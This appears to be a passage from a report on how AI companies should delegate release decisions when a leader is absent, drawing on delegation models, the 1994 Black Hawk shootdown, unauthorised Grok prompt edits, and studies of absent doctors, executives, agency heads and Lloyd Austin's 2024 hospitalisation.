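A cap is a compromise between the two. The deputy may choose anything up to 1 − b. When θ is below 1 − 2b, the cap makes no difference, and the deputy overshoots by b as before. When θ is higher, the deputy would like to exceed the cap and settles for 1 − b, which is somewhere between b too high and b too low. Adding up the two parts gives the average loss:

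(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

According to Ball and Gao, the best cap is in general the choice the leader would make knowing only that the cap is restraining the deputy. Here the cap restrains the deputy when θ lies between 1 − 2b and 1, so the best cap is the midpoint of that range, 1 − b.

If b is 0.2, the loss is 0.040 under full discretion, 0.083 under the freeze and 0.029 under the cap. Full discretion is better than the freeze only while b is below 0.289, the square root of 1/12. The cap is better than the freeze until b reaches 0.5. At that point the cap has fallen to 0.5, and the deputy always chooses 0.5 because they never want less.

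The deputy's preferences may also move away from the leader's during an absence, because the deputy hears from the product team every day and from the leader rarely or never. Suppose b starts at 0.05 and grows by 0.05 a week. This rate is illustrative and not based on measurements.

| Weeks away | b | Full discretion | Cap at 1 − b | Freeze at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
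| 3 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Full discretion becomes worse than the freeze after about 4.8 weeks. An arrangement that is right for a two-week holiday can therefore be wrong for a two-month illness, which is one reason to give a deputy's powers an expiry date.

The figures for the cap are too favourable because they assume that somebody lowers it every week as b grows, which an absent leader can't do. If the leader sets the cap at 0.95 before leaving, the right level for a b of 0.05, and nobody changes it, the freeze becomes the better choice after about 5.8 weeks. A cap of 0.75 causes a larger loss at first (0.007 on the first day, compared with 0.002) but remains better than the freeze for about seven weeks. A leader who doesn't know how long they will be away should probably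 set a lower cap than seems necessary on the first day.

A simple cap isn't always the best limit. According to Ball and Gao, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that the leader does better to offer only two options if the deputy's bias varies enough with circumstances. Alonso and Matouschek found in *Optimal delegation* (2008) that a continuous range of choices is best when the leader's and deputy's preferences are close enough.

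All the averages above also depend on knowing the odds, and nobody knows the odds for a new kind of AI model. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the leader has no idea which circumstances are likely and wants to keep the largest possible loss small. That loss is still b² under full discretion, but it is now 0.25 under the freeze, because the right answer might be 0 or 1. No fixed cap can beat full discretion by this standard, since any limit that leaves the deputy real room will sometimes let them choose exactly what they want. But the cap of 1 − b does no worse. At a b of 0.2, the largest possible loss is 0.04 with or without the cap, so a leader who is unsure of the odds can impose it without increasing that loss.

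He and colleagues find that the leader can do better still by setting the deputy's limits by lottery. If b is 0.5, the leader could fix openness at 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise let the deputy choose anything from 0.5 to 1. This reduces the worst loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. A board is unlikely to approve a lottery over a deputy's powers, but the best rule also has a more practical feature. It always allows a low default, forbids modest steps above it and sometimes allows larger ones. A deputy who wants slightly too much openness then stays at the default, because the next permitted step is too big. Without the lottery, such a gap doesn't improve the worst case, so the mathematics gives only limited support for copying it.

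The most serious weakness of the delegation model for release decisions is how it treats catastrophe. Its squared-error loss makes an overly open release as bad as an equally overcautious one, and it keeps every loss small enough for later successes to offset. If only the first assumption is changed, so that too much openness is ten times as bad as too little, the best fixed setting drops from 0.5 to 0.24, and full discretion becomes worse than a freeze at that setting after less than two weeks. If too much openness is a hundred times as bad, full discretion becomes worse within the first day.

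Even these figures average disasters in with other losses, but no number of well-judged launches makes up for a deputy publishing the weights of a model that helps somebody kill thousands of people. The delegation model also assumes that the leader knows b, that the deputy learns θ exactly, and that nobody can call the leader or delay the decision for a week. It is useful for comparing arrangements, but a company shouldn't use it to calculate how many weeks a deputy may serve.

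### Deputies who do too little

If a deputy wants less openness than the leader, b is negative, and full discretion is just as bad for the leader. Some deputies are more cautious about AI, while others want to protect their own position. A deputy who uses the leader's authority to approve a release that goes wrong has made a visible mistake, but one who leaves the decision for the leader will often escape blame.

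A deputy may turn down a launch out of worry about its risks or out of worry about overstepping their authority. These two kinds of caution can lead to different decisions when a training run needs to be stopped. A deputy worried about the run's risks will pause it, but one worried about overstepping may let it continue, since pausing also uses the leader's power and an expensive pause may annoy people. A company that has seen its deputy turn down two launches therefore can't assume that the same person would halt a dangerous run.

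Checking a deputy more closely can make this worse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which of several projects is worth doing. A superior who learns enough chooses the project they prefer, whatever the subordinate proposes. Otherwise they accept the proposal, because overruling someone better informed would probably lead to a worse choice.

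A subordinate has less reason to investigate as the superior becomes more likely to decide alone. If the probability of that rises from 20% to 60%, the share of cases in which the subordinate's work can matter falls from 80% to 40%, which halves the expected benefit of each hour of work. A deputy who expects the leader to phone in and settle every difficult release has little reason to study the test results carefully. A deputy with the final word has more reason to do so, but the leader loses control over the decision.

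By contrast, Aghion and Tirole argue that more checking does improve behaviour when both people know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes. This suggests checking strictly whether a deputy obtained the required reports and stayed within their powers, but being slower to second-guess their judgment of mixed evidence. The theory doesn't justify leaving a deputy unsupervised.

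A leader can keep formal authority over releases and still lose control of them. A leader on medical leave who reads a one-page summary every Friday will approve nearly everything, because they don't know enough to object. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and a leader recovering from surgery who has an hour to reply faces both.

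A deputy who often disagrees with such a leader may also gain by sharing less information, because a better-informed leader is more likely to overrule the deputy. Aghion and Tirole show that in this situation a subordinate communicates more when given the final word, because the superior can no longer use the information to take the decision away. A company that wants candid weekly reports from its deputy is therefore asking for information that makes it easier to overrule the deputy.

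Aghion and Tirole discuss a middle course in which the subordinate can start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later at some cost. The superior then steps in only when the project would otherwise cause a large loss. This arrangement could suit a limited trial on the company's own servers, but not the publication of a model's weights.

Ball and Gao find that when a deputy must work to become informed, a leader can do better with a slightly biased deputy than with one whose preferences match exactly. This holds for some levels of effort needed to gather information. An ignorant deputy falls back on the choice that looks best on average, and the leader can push them to investigate by forbidding that choice. If their preferences match, the forbidden choice is also the one the leader would prefer under uncertainty, so the leader loses more by forbidding it than if their preferences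 differed slightly. The result holds only for a small bias, so it doesn't support letting the head of product approve launches. It does suggest that a leader who picks a deputy only for agreeing with them may get someone who doesn't look very hard at the evidence.

### Small exceptions that become routine

Drift can also develop in an organisation where nobody set out to change anything. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, calls this "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He developed the idea to explain an accident over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994, in which two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard.

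The aircraft belonged to an operation that protected Kurdish refugees after the Gulf War, partly by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were directing both the fighters and the helicopters. The pilots and controllers were applying the commanders' rules without the commanders watching, much as a deputy does, although the commanders were not absent in this report's sense.

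One of those rules required fighters to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters received an official exception because they made frequent trips to Zakhu, a town in the protected area. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that nobody told the fighter pilots about it. The pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone because almost everyone involved had repeatedly told them so.

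A second exception developed without anyone approving it. One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another took over once they were inside. Crews had stopped making this handover for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues think this was probably for efficiency, because the helicopters usually stayed near the border for a short time and handing them over twice seemed wasteful. The crews had no written guidance on helicopters, so they adapted their practice for other aircraft. Skipping the handover seemed safe until the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The first controller thought they were still near the border, and the second didn't know about them.

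The drift that morning had other causes too. Commanders had written deliberately cautious rules on when to fire, but briefings had simplified them, leaving some pilots unaware of important conditions. The pilots may also have felt hurried by competition. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative office of the US Congress, records an unusually intense rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots, which one official thought might have led to a rush to shoot. F-16s were due in the zone soon afterwards, and their pilots might have got the credit.

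Several people in a position to prevent the accident did too little. When the helicopters' symbol came loose on the radar display, a surveillance officer flagged it on the senior director's screen. The director didn't respond, and the flag disappeared after 60 seconds. Another officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, had the power to call off an attack but gave no order. After the accident, one of the operation's senior commanders testified that this officer had no such power, but GAO found that the commander was wrong. If even a senior commander can be mistaken about who has the authority to stop an attack, it isn't surprising that the officer who has it hesitates.

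The AWACS crew was also new. It was their first day working together, after one incomplete simulator session. The maps and rules in that session were out of date, and the list of friendly aircraft left out the Black Hawks. Experienced staff had come along to explain how things really worked in the zone, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area to read and nap. A deputy who takes over with an old briefing note and a predecessor who is "available for questions" could have about as little help.

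Investigators disagreed about how much practical drift explains. Snook concluded that everybody had behaved much as theory would predict. The Air Force's investigation board described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the top. GAO put more weight on the pilots' discipline. The pilots didn't report the unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, although a standing order required it and there was evidence that they knew this. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off an intercept, and the operation's director had repeated the reporting rule aloud. This looks more like disobedience than slow drift. Disobedience needs a different remedy, because rewriting a procedure to match practice won't help with people who ignore a rule they know.

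An AI company could develop the same kind of unwritten exception. Suppose the safety team agrees that minor updates to a released model can skip the full review, because the first ten changed almost nothing. A deputy who takes over the next month will learn this as the normal procedure. If the eleventh update makes the model much better at cyberattacks, the deputy may approve it without a full review, not realising that the leader never meant to exempt such an update.

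### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI provides an AI example of people departing from policy without permission. In February and May 2025, employees changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before it answers anyone, so one edited sentence can alter its replies to millions of people without any retraining. No public account links either change to a leader's absence, and xAI didn't describe the people responsible as anyone's deputies.

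In February, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made a change that they "thought would help without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

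eWeek quotes Babuschkin's further explanation that the employee had seen negative posts about Grok on X, Musk's social network. If that is right, the employee was under a mild form of outside pressure and guessed what the company would want. xAI called the result contrary to its values. The change had also gone through a review of some kind. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that reviewers missed it before a larger update went live.

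The second change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and a streaming service. xAI said that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's internal policies, and that the change had "circumvented" its review process (Newsday, 2025). Grok's answers echoed views that Musk had often expressed in public. xAI's published explanation didn't name the employee or give a motive, so it is unclear whether the employee was guessing at Musk's wishes, pursuing their own politics or had some other motive.

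The review failed in February because reviewers missed the important line in an update, and in May because someone bypassed the review. More careful reviewers might have caught the February change, but preventing the May change required technical controls that stop any one person from changing the prompt alone.

xAI promised such controls in May, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, along with public release of its prompts. Outsiders had trouble confirming that either measure worked. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), written in July after Grok had posted antisemitic comments, lawmakers asked which checks the company had actually introduced. That month the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts did not appear in its published prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison attributes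 the gap to a manual process for updating the public copy. A published record of decisions is of limited use to a returning leader if someone has to remember to update it.

Grok's later behavior makes the February change harder to judge. The Decoder found that by April 13 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and gave a noncommittal answer instead. The Decoder thought this change looked intentional. If it was, xAI may have approved something close to what its employee had wanted two months earlier. To judge how far the employee had departed from the leader's policy, a reviewer would need to know what the policy was in February, preferably from a document written at the time.

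### When the leader's policy is out of date

A deputy might argue that the leader's policy is now wrong and that departing from it is an improvement. This can be true, as OpenAI's rewrite of its own framework during the Astra review suggests. In northern Iraq, commanders had reorganised their operation after its mission changed in September 1991 but had not updated the written plan, so crews had to improvise to get anything done.

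Judging deputies' decisions against the policy properly applied, rather than its exact wording, answers part of the objection. If a leader wrote a rule about one kind of test and a better test has since replaced it, a deputy who uses the new test is still following the policy. The objection is harder to answer when a deputy understands what the leader wants but thinks the leader accepts too little risk, or too much.

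Suppose the leader's policy in the delegation model is too cautious by an amount d, so the right choice is θ + d. Someone who applies the policy perfectly still misses the right choice by d. The deputy, who chooses θ + b, misses it by the difference between b and d. The deputy therefore does better than the policy whenever d is more than half of b. If b is 0.2, the deputy does better when the policy is too cautious by more than 0.1.

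Nobody can infer d from the deputy's confidence. A deputy who likes launches will sincerely believe the leader's caution is out of date whether d is 0.2 or zero. A good result isn't conclusive either. AWACS crews had skipped the helicopter handover many times without harm, and each uneventful flight made the shortcut look more sensible. A deputy who thinks the policy is wrong should therefore make the case to someone with the authority to change it, and follow the policy in the meantime unless waiting would be dangerous.

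Even a helpful departure from policy can do harm if the leader doesn't know about it. The head of one F-16 squadron in the Iraq operation obtained the Black Hawks' flight schedules on his own initiative, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The operation's commander flew with that squadron, saw the schedules at its briefings and assumed that every squadron had them, but the F-15 pilots didn't.

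## What studies find when senior people are away

Studies of what happens when senior doctors, company chiefs and agency heads are away have mixed results. Some heart patients in American teaching hospitals were more likely to survive while cardiologists were at conferences. Danish companies earned less when their chief executives were in hospital, and US government agencies whose top jobs stayed vacant for years got lower ratings. None of these studies covers AI releases, and nearly all measure outcomes, which can be a poor guide to drift because a deputy can get good or bad results whether or not they follow the leader's policy.

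### Heart and trauma specialists at conferences

Two big cardiology conferences take thousands of American heart specialists away from their hospitals each year, on dates unrelated to when people fall ill. *Mortality and Treatment Patterns Among Patients Hospitalized With Acute Cardiovascular Conditions During Dates of National Cardiology Meetings* (Jena and colleagues, 2015) covers patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It compares those admitted during the conferences with those admitted on the same weekdays in the weeks before and after.

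Jena and colleagues found that 17.5% of high-risk heart failure patients who arrived at teaching hospitals during a national cardiology conference died within 30 days, compared with 24.8% of those who arrived on other dates. For cardiac arrest, the figures were 59.1% and 69.4%. They found no such difference at non-teaching hospitals or among low-risk patients.

Jena and colleagues didn't know which doctors had travelled, so they compared dates rather than doctors, and their results don't show that specialists are bad for patients. The staff who stayed behind may have had fewer planned procedures and more time for emergencies. They may also have treated the sickest patients less aggressively. During conferences, 20.8% of high-risk heart attack patients at teaching hospitals had a procedure to open a blocked artery, compared with 28.2% on other dates, and about the same proportion died. The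 hospitals therefore made different decisions while senior people were away, with no visible harm. Finding out whether that was drift would require asking the absent cardiologists which of those patients they would have given the procedure.

Results for injured patients are less encouraging. *The conference effect* compared US trauma patients who arrived during national surgery meetings with those who arrived at other times. Overall, about 6% died in both groups. But at hospitals not verified by the American College of Surgeons, the odds of death were about 20% higher during meetings, while verified hospitals showed no change. For gunshot, stab and other penetrating wounds at the unverified hospitals, predicted mortality rose from 12% to 16%.

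The unverified hospitals behind this result were still top-level trauma centres by state designation. The verified hospitals may have arranged better cover, but they may also have differed in other ways. The researchers found this result only after dividing the patients into several groups, which makes a chance result more likely.

*Mortality in trauma patients admitted during, before, and after national academic emergency medicine and trauma surgery meeting dates in Japan* found no significant difference in mortality among about 7,500 patients. During meetings, 7.3% died, compared with 8.0% before them and 8.5% after. Even with that many patients, the estimates are imprecise. After adjustment, the odds of death before a meeting could plausibly have been from 11% lower to 56% higher than during one.

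### Senior doctors who are a phone call away

Conference studies can't control who stays behind. *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin et al., 2013) avoided this problem by randomly choosing, over a year at one American teaching hospital, the weeks in which a specialist would stay in the unit overnight. In the other weeks, trainee doctors ran the unit and could phone a specialist. Having the specialist there did not shorten patients' stays or reduce deaths. The trial compared having a specialist in the unit with having one available by phone, so it can't show what would have happened with nobody to call.

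Three Dutch intensive care units used a similar arrangement, with clear rules about when the specialist had to come in. *Off hour admission to an intensivist-led ICU is not associated with increased mortality* describes specialists who were usually away from the unit overnight but had no other duties while on call. They came in to see every unstable patient and personally supervised every critical procedure, such as putting in a breathing tube. Junior doctors had authority over the ordinary work of the night, and in two of the hospitals one was always within five minutes' reach. Patients who arrived during these hours were no more likely to die than those who arrived at other times.

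A specialist's presence may affect when decisions happen even if it doesn't affect how many patients survive. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* studied 3,553 patients who died after entering one of 27 American intensive care units. In units with a specialist at night, patients died about 2.5 days sooner after admission, and their odds of dying at night were 25% lower. Specialists may have talked with families earlier about ending treatment, a conversation a junior doctor might have left for somebody else. That would explain the shorter stays better than the lower odds of dying at night, and the study could not establish a cause for either.

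Closer daytime supervision has also had modest effects. Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*, randomly assigned senior doctors either to join trainees on their daily rounds of existing patients or to let them do the rounds alone. Trainees' patients suffered 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 without. The 15% difference was not statistically significant, so closer supervision may have prevented a useful number of errors or none.

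*A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* tested smaller teams at a Los Angeles hospital. Adding a senior doctor reduced the number of trainees for each senior from five to two or three. Both trainees and seniors preferred the change, but patients did no better or worse. The smaller teams treated only 184 patients, so the study could easily have missed a difference in uncommon outcomes such as death.

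These results don't mean that trainees can manage without seniors. *Is the presence of medical trainees associated with increased mortality with weekend admission?* found that hospitals with many trainees had the highest burden of deaths after weekend admissions. It called for a closer look at supervision but couldn't show that supervision was the cause. *Doctors-in-training support strategy from incident report point of view* warns that too much supervision can also do harm, by holding back trainees' competence and so putting later patients at risk. Similarly, a company whose leader makes every release decision personally may have an unprepared deputy when it needs one.

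### Chief executives in hospital

Denmark is a good place to study absent chief executives because companies must tell the government who their chief executive is, and a national register records hospital stays. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, combined these records for 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012. For each firm, they compared years when a chief executive was hospitalized with years when the same chief executive was not, so permanent differences between firms or chief executives could not bias the comparison.

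A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 5.8%, or half a percentage point. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. When other senior managers were in hospital, the effect was about half as large.

Bennedsen and colleagues checked whether falling profits might cause illness through stress, and whether chief executives might schedule treatment for a quiet year. They repeated the analysis with only illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress, and then with only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. Both analyses supported the original results. Firms whose chief executives later went into hospital also weren't doing worse beforehand.

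The effect depends on how long the hospital stay lasts. A 2012 draft of the same study, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, gives the fullest breakdown by length of stay, though for a smaller sample of 8,798 firms. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen works, summarised the final version.

| Length of hospital stay | Change in operating profitability, 2012 draft | Change reported by INSEAD for the final study |
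|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 days | No meaningful change | Not given |
| 5 days or more | Down 7.6% | Down 7% for stays of 5 to 7 days |
| 10 days or more | Down 12%, or 1.12 percentage points | Down a full percentage point |
| 30 days or more | No clear further fall | Not given |

These figures differ from the 5.8% for a ten-day stay because they measure something different. The draft's corresponding ten-day figure was 4%, calculated by multiplying an estimated average effect per day by ten. The 12% covers everyone who stayed at least ten days, including people who stayed much longer.

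People who go into hospital also miss far more work than the days they spend there. Danish employees with a stay of four to six days missed an average of 39 days of work a year, compared with seven for those who had not been in hospital. A five-day stay may therefore mean more than a month in which the chief executive pays less attention to the business and answers only some messages. In the draft, profits were still lower the following year but had recovered a year later.

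The draft also found that a ten-day stay cut the rate of investment by at least 16%, a much larger relative fall than in profits. Firms evidently kept running but put off expanding. The final study found no unusual hiring or firing of senior managers around these absences, so most firms seem to have coped with the people they had. The damage was larger in family firms and in firms with no board, where fewer people could take over the chief executive's decisions.

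Most of these were medium-sized private companies. In the draft, average sales were about $25 million a year. A large AI company has far more senior staff to share the work. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, by Janke, Propper and Sadun, found little evidence that chief executives of large English public hospitals affected hospital production. The study examined differences between chief executives, not absences, but its result is a reason not to apply the Danish percentages to every large organisation.

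Studies of interim chief executives come closer to showing what deputies do with their power. *The Use of an Interim CEO During Succession Episodes and Firm Performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010) found that companies which appointed one performed worse and were more likely to fail later, although the damage was smaller when the board's chair took the job. Companies that need an interim chief are often already in trouble, so the interim may not be responsible for all of this. *Passing Probation* (Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that interim chiefs tended to use accounting choices to make earnings look better, and that doing so improved their chances of getting the permanent job. A deputy who wants to keep the office may likewise favour decisions that look good before the board chooses.

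### Government agencies without a confirmed head

More than 1,100 US government jobs require Senate confirmation. When one is vacant, an acting official usually does the work, although the duties are sometimes delegated to a lower-ranking official. A vacancy differs from a leader's sick leave because the previous leader isn't coming back and the next one may have other plans. But the acting official is still a deputy, because the president's policy still applies.

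Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, used a 2020 survey in which senior federal executives rated how well their agencies carried out their missions, and averaged the ratings for each of 77 agencies on a scale from 1 to 5. The agencies had lacked a confirmed head for an average of 17 months since January 2017, or about 40% of the time. Each year of vacancy went with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. An agency whose top job had been vacant throughout scored 0.25 to 0.46 points lower than one with no vacancy. The upper figure is about one standard deviation, a typical distance between an agency's rating and the average.

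Executives in agencies with long vacancies were less likely to agree that their agency was investing now for future success. Two years of vacancy was associated with a score about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale. But their views on whether the agency had a sense of urgency about getting things done did not clearly differ. Daily work seems to have continued at its usual pace while preparation for the future suffered.

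Kathleen McGettigan's position as acting director of the Office of Personnel Management helps explain this. McGettigan, a career civil servant, ran the office from January to June 2021. It had a long-standing backlog of retirement claims, which staff processed by hand. Automating the work would have taken years and the cooperation of hundreds of agencies. As Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, McGettigan could not expect to see such a reform through. Her staff had good reason not to put much effort into a project that the next director might drop, and outside groups had reason to wait.

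The evidence from this survey has serious weaknesses. Only 9.1% of the executives who received the survey completed it, and it covers a single point in one administration. It may also be harder to find leaders for troubled agencies. Piper and Lewis tried to account for this by including earlier ratings of each agency's workforce, but they calculate that an unmeasured factor could make their result statistically insignificant if it explained just over 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance.

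People may rate their own agencies too favorably, so Richardson and colleagues also used 4,555 ratings from executives who worked elsewhere in government. Each year of vacancy was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower on a scale that ran from about −2 to 1.4. The result held when they left out agencies on which Republican and Democratic executives disagreed. Because these ratings came from the same 2020 survey, they are only a partly independent check.

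The harm appeared early and then levelled off. Based on the published coefficients for all agencies, the first year of vacancy was associated with a fall of about 0.29, the second with a further 0.18 and the third with 0.06. Richardson and colleagues suggest that staff and outsiders eventually start treating the acting leader as someone who will stay, and that the acting leader becomes more willing to take on difficult problems.

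Acting leaders can also do the job well. O'Connell (2020) argues in *Actings* that they bring needed expertise and stability, and that senators may sometimes prefer them to the president's nominees. In a later review, O'Connell (2025) cites a study of 42 agencies in which senior employees were at times slightly more satisfied with their jobs during a vacancy, perhaps because they had more responsibility. The review also covers a study of 41 government failures between 2001 and 2014, which found that vacancies and delayed appointments contributed to eight of them.

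Acting leaders' own assessments of their work are not much use. In a government survey that O'Connell describes, all but one of the acting inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct, said their acting status had no effect on their office's ability to plan and do its work, but a quarter of their employees said the effect was negative.

Acting and confirmed leaders are also hard to compare because presidents choose when to use each. Kinane (2021), in *Control without Confirmation*, studied vacancies in 15 departments from 1977 to 2016 and argues that presidents leave jobs empty or fill them temporarily as a strategy. According to O'Connell's review, Kinane found that temporary appointees were more likely in important jobs when a president wanted an agency to do more. An acting leader chosen for that purpose might follow the president's policy more closely than a confirmed one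 would. Poor ratings for the agency would then not be evidence for or against drift.

*Strategy and Consequences of the “Broken” Appointments Process*, a Vanderbilt thesis, comes closer to measuring drift. It compared agencies' stated goals under the Obama and Trump administrations and found that agencies without confirmed leaders responded less to the new administration. Their deputies may have departed from the president's policy by continuing what they were already doing. The thesis also found that vacancies weakened the president's perceived influence less at agencies overseen by several layers of political appointees, which suggests that other people who know the leader's policy can partly make up for the leader's absence.

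### Why the same kind of absence can help or harm

The hospital studies mostly concern work that doctors do every day. A trainee who treats a patient with heart failure has treated others, can follow written guidance and will learn within hours if the patient gets worse. The company and government studies also include decisions about what to build or reform, which come up less often and take years to judge. The fall in Danish firms' investment and the federal executives' answers about the future both suggest that such decisions suffer before routine work does.

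The organisations also differed in how well they had prepared for absences, which may explain their different results. The Dutch junior doctors knew which patients needed a specialist and could get one to the bedside, while a Danish firm without a board might have had no plan for its chief executive's illness. The American trauma results fit this explanation only if verification reflects better cover. No study here randomly assigned deputies either to use a written protocol or to improvise, so the value of preparation is an inference from comparing very different organisations.

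The length of an absence also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other differences. The medical absences lasted a night or a few days, and other specialists could usually still be reached, while the government vacancies lasted months or years. We therefore can't learn from a hospital conference study what would happen if cardiologists were away for months, or from the agency ratings whether a two-week vacancy does any harm.

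At an AI company, pausing a training run after a security alert is fairly similar to intensive care, because staff can practise it, write down the conditions for it and call for help. Approving the first release of a much more capable model is more like a decision about an agency's direction. It happens a few times a year, the evidence can be as mixed as it was for GPT-6 Astra, and serious harm may take months to appear or never appear. The reassuring medical results therefore support letting a trained deputy pause a run much more than letting the same deputy approve a release.

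The agency ratings fell quickly at first and then levelled off, whereas in the delegation model losses grow at an increasing rate as a deputy's preferences move away from the leader's. The two don't necessarily conflict, since executives were rating how well an agency did its job, not whose policy it followed. If ratings recover because everyone has accepted the acting leader's priorities as permanent, the organisation may be working better even as its policy moves further from what the leader wanted.

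## Handing over authority: who declares the absence, who takes over and who is told

None of the studies of absent leaders followed the handover itself, the hours when one person stops deciding and another starts. The most detailed account of a handover is about the US Department of Defense, where Kathleen Hicks was acting secretary for three days in January 2024 without knowing it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the department's internal watchdog, interviewed 44 people and searched 56 million messages and files to establish who had known what.

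A complete handover has seven steps. An event triggers it, whether or not the leader agrees, and a person or body declares the absence. Authority passes to the first available deputy on a ranked list, and the deputy accepts it. Everyone affected is told, someone records the handover, and the leader later takes the authority back by a procedure set in advance.

### Lloyd Austin in hospital, January 2024

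Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had surgery for prostate cancer under general anaesthetic on December 22, 2023. He handed certain powers to Hicks, his deputy, for about 36 hours and did not tell her why. He returned to hospital with complications on New Year's Day.

| When | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 8:20 p.m. | An ambulance brings Austin to Walter Reed military hospital in severe pain. He keeps his powers and cancels two days of meetings. | His security team and, overnight, a junior military assistant |
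| January 2, 1:54 p.m. | A security officer reports that doctors have moved Austin to intensive care. | His senior military assistant learns within minutes |
| January 2, 2:22 p.m. | Austin's staff transfer his powers to Hicks, who is on holiday in Puerto Rico. | Hicks knows about the transfer but not the hospital |
| January 2, about 2:30 p.m. | Austin's chief of staff, Kelly Magsamen, at home with flu, hears about both. | Austin's senior aides |
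| January 4, afternoon | Magsamen informs Hicks's chief of staff and the White House. | Hicks and the president's advisers |
| January 5 | The Pentagon informs Congress and the public. Austin takes his powers back at 7 p.m. | Everyone |
| January 6 and 8 | Doctors sedate Austin for two procedures. He keeps his powers. | Neither Hicks nor Magsamen |

Hicks learned of the transfer from a text message at 2:16 p.m. on January 2. Austin's junior military assistant had told her aide only that there was a "medical situation". She replied two minutes later that she would carry on with her plans unless somebody needed her to change them. She had secure equipment and support staff with her. An hour later, while walking down a street in San Juan, she responded to a request from her office within five minutes.

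Hicks was able to act, but for nearly 48 hours she didn't know that Austin was in hospital. On the morning of January 4, by her account, his staff told hers that he was receiving intelligence updates and reading the president's daily briefing. That same day, Austin told his security team through a nurse that he wanted no contact with anyone except the president. General Charles Brown, the country's most senior military officer, recalled hearing on January 2 that Austin was in intensive care, but didn't recall hearing that Hicks had taken over.

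Both staffs also misunderstood the transfer, thinking they were passing on only certain operational powers. By law, the deputy automatically becomes acting secretary, with all the powers of the office, as soon as the secretary can't do the job. Hicks was therefore acting secretary, but everyone around her treated her as a delegate. Army Secretary Christine Wormuth, who was next in line after Hicks, knew nothing about the transfer.

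Federal rules required the Pentagon to phone the White House within minutes of a cabinet member's incapacitation. Magsamen called two days after the transfer. Austin's aides had assumed the White House knew, because they had heard that hospital staff were informing the president's medical unit. President Biden found out only on January 4, according to Dayton Daily News' *Austin failed to tell Congress or the White House about his health*.

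The Department of Defense's *Unclassified Summary of 30-Day Review* (2024) found no ill intent. It explains that privacy law kept doctors from talking, aides hesitated to pry, and Austin's condition kept changing. Magsamen, who ordered that review, was one of the people whose conduct it covered. The DoD Office of Inspector General's independent *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions Related to the Secretary of Defense's Hospitalizations* (2025) put more weight on Austin's own wish for privacy. It concluded, largely from what those involved said and did at the time, that he had told his security officer "we're not notifying anybody". Austin denied telling the officer not to notify anyone. In announcing the report, Inspector General Robert Storch said his office had found no harm to military operations, but the episode had increased the risks unnecessarily. Austin accepted all 20 of the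 report's recommendations.

### Triggers that don't depend on the leader

On the first night, a security officer asked Austin whether he wanted to transfer his powers. The officer said Austin declined, and Austin later didn't recall the conversation. At the time, he was in severe pain and expected to go home within a couple of hours. A leader in that position is a poor judge of their own condition and how long it will last.

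Austin's authority was eventually transferred because a defence secretary must be able to take a classified call at any moment, and staff couldn't get a secure phone to him in intensive care. That test did not depend on Austin's opinion. The transfer took effect 28 minutes after the security officer reported his move to intensive care.

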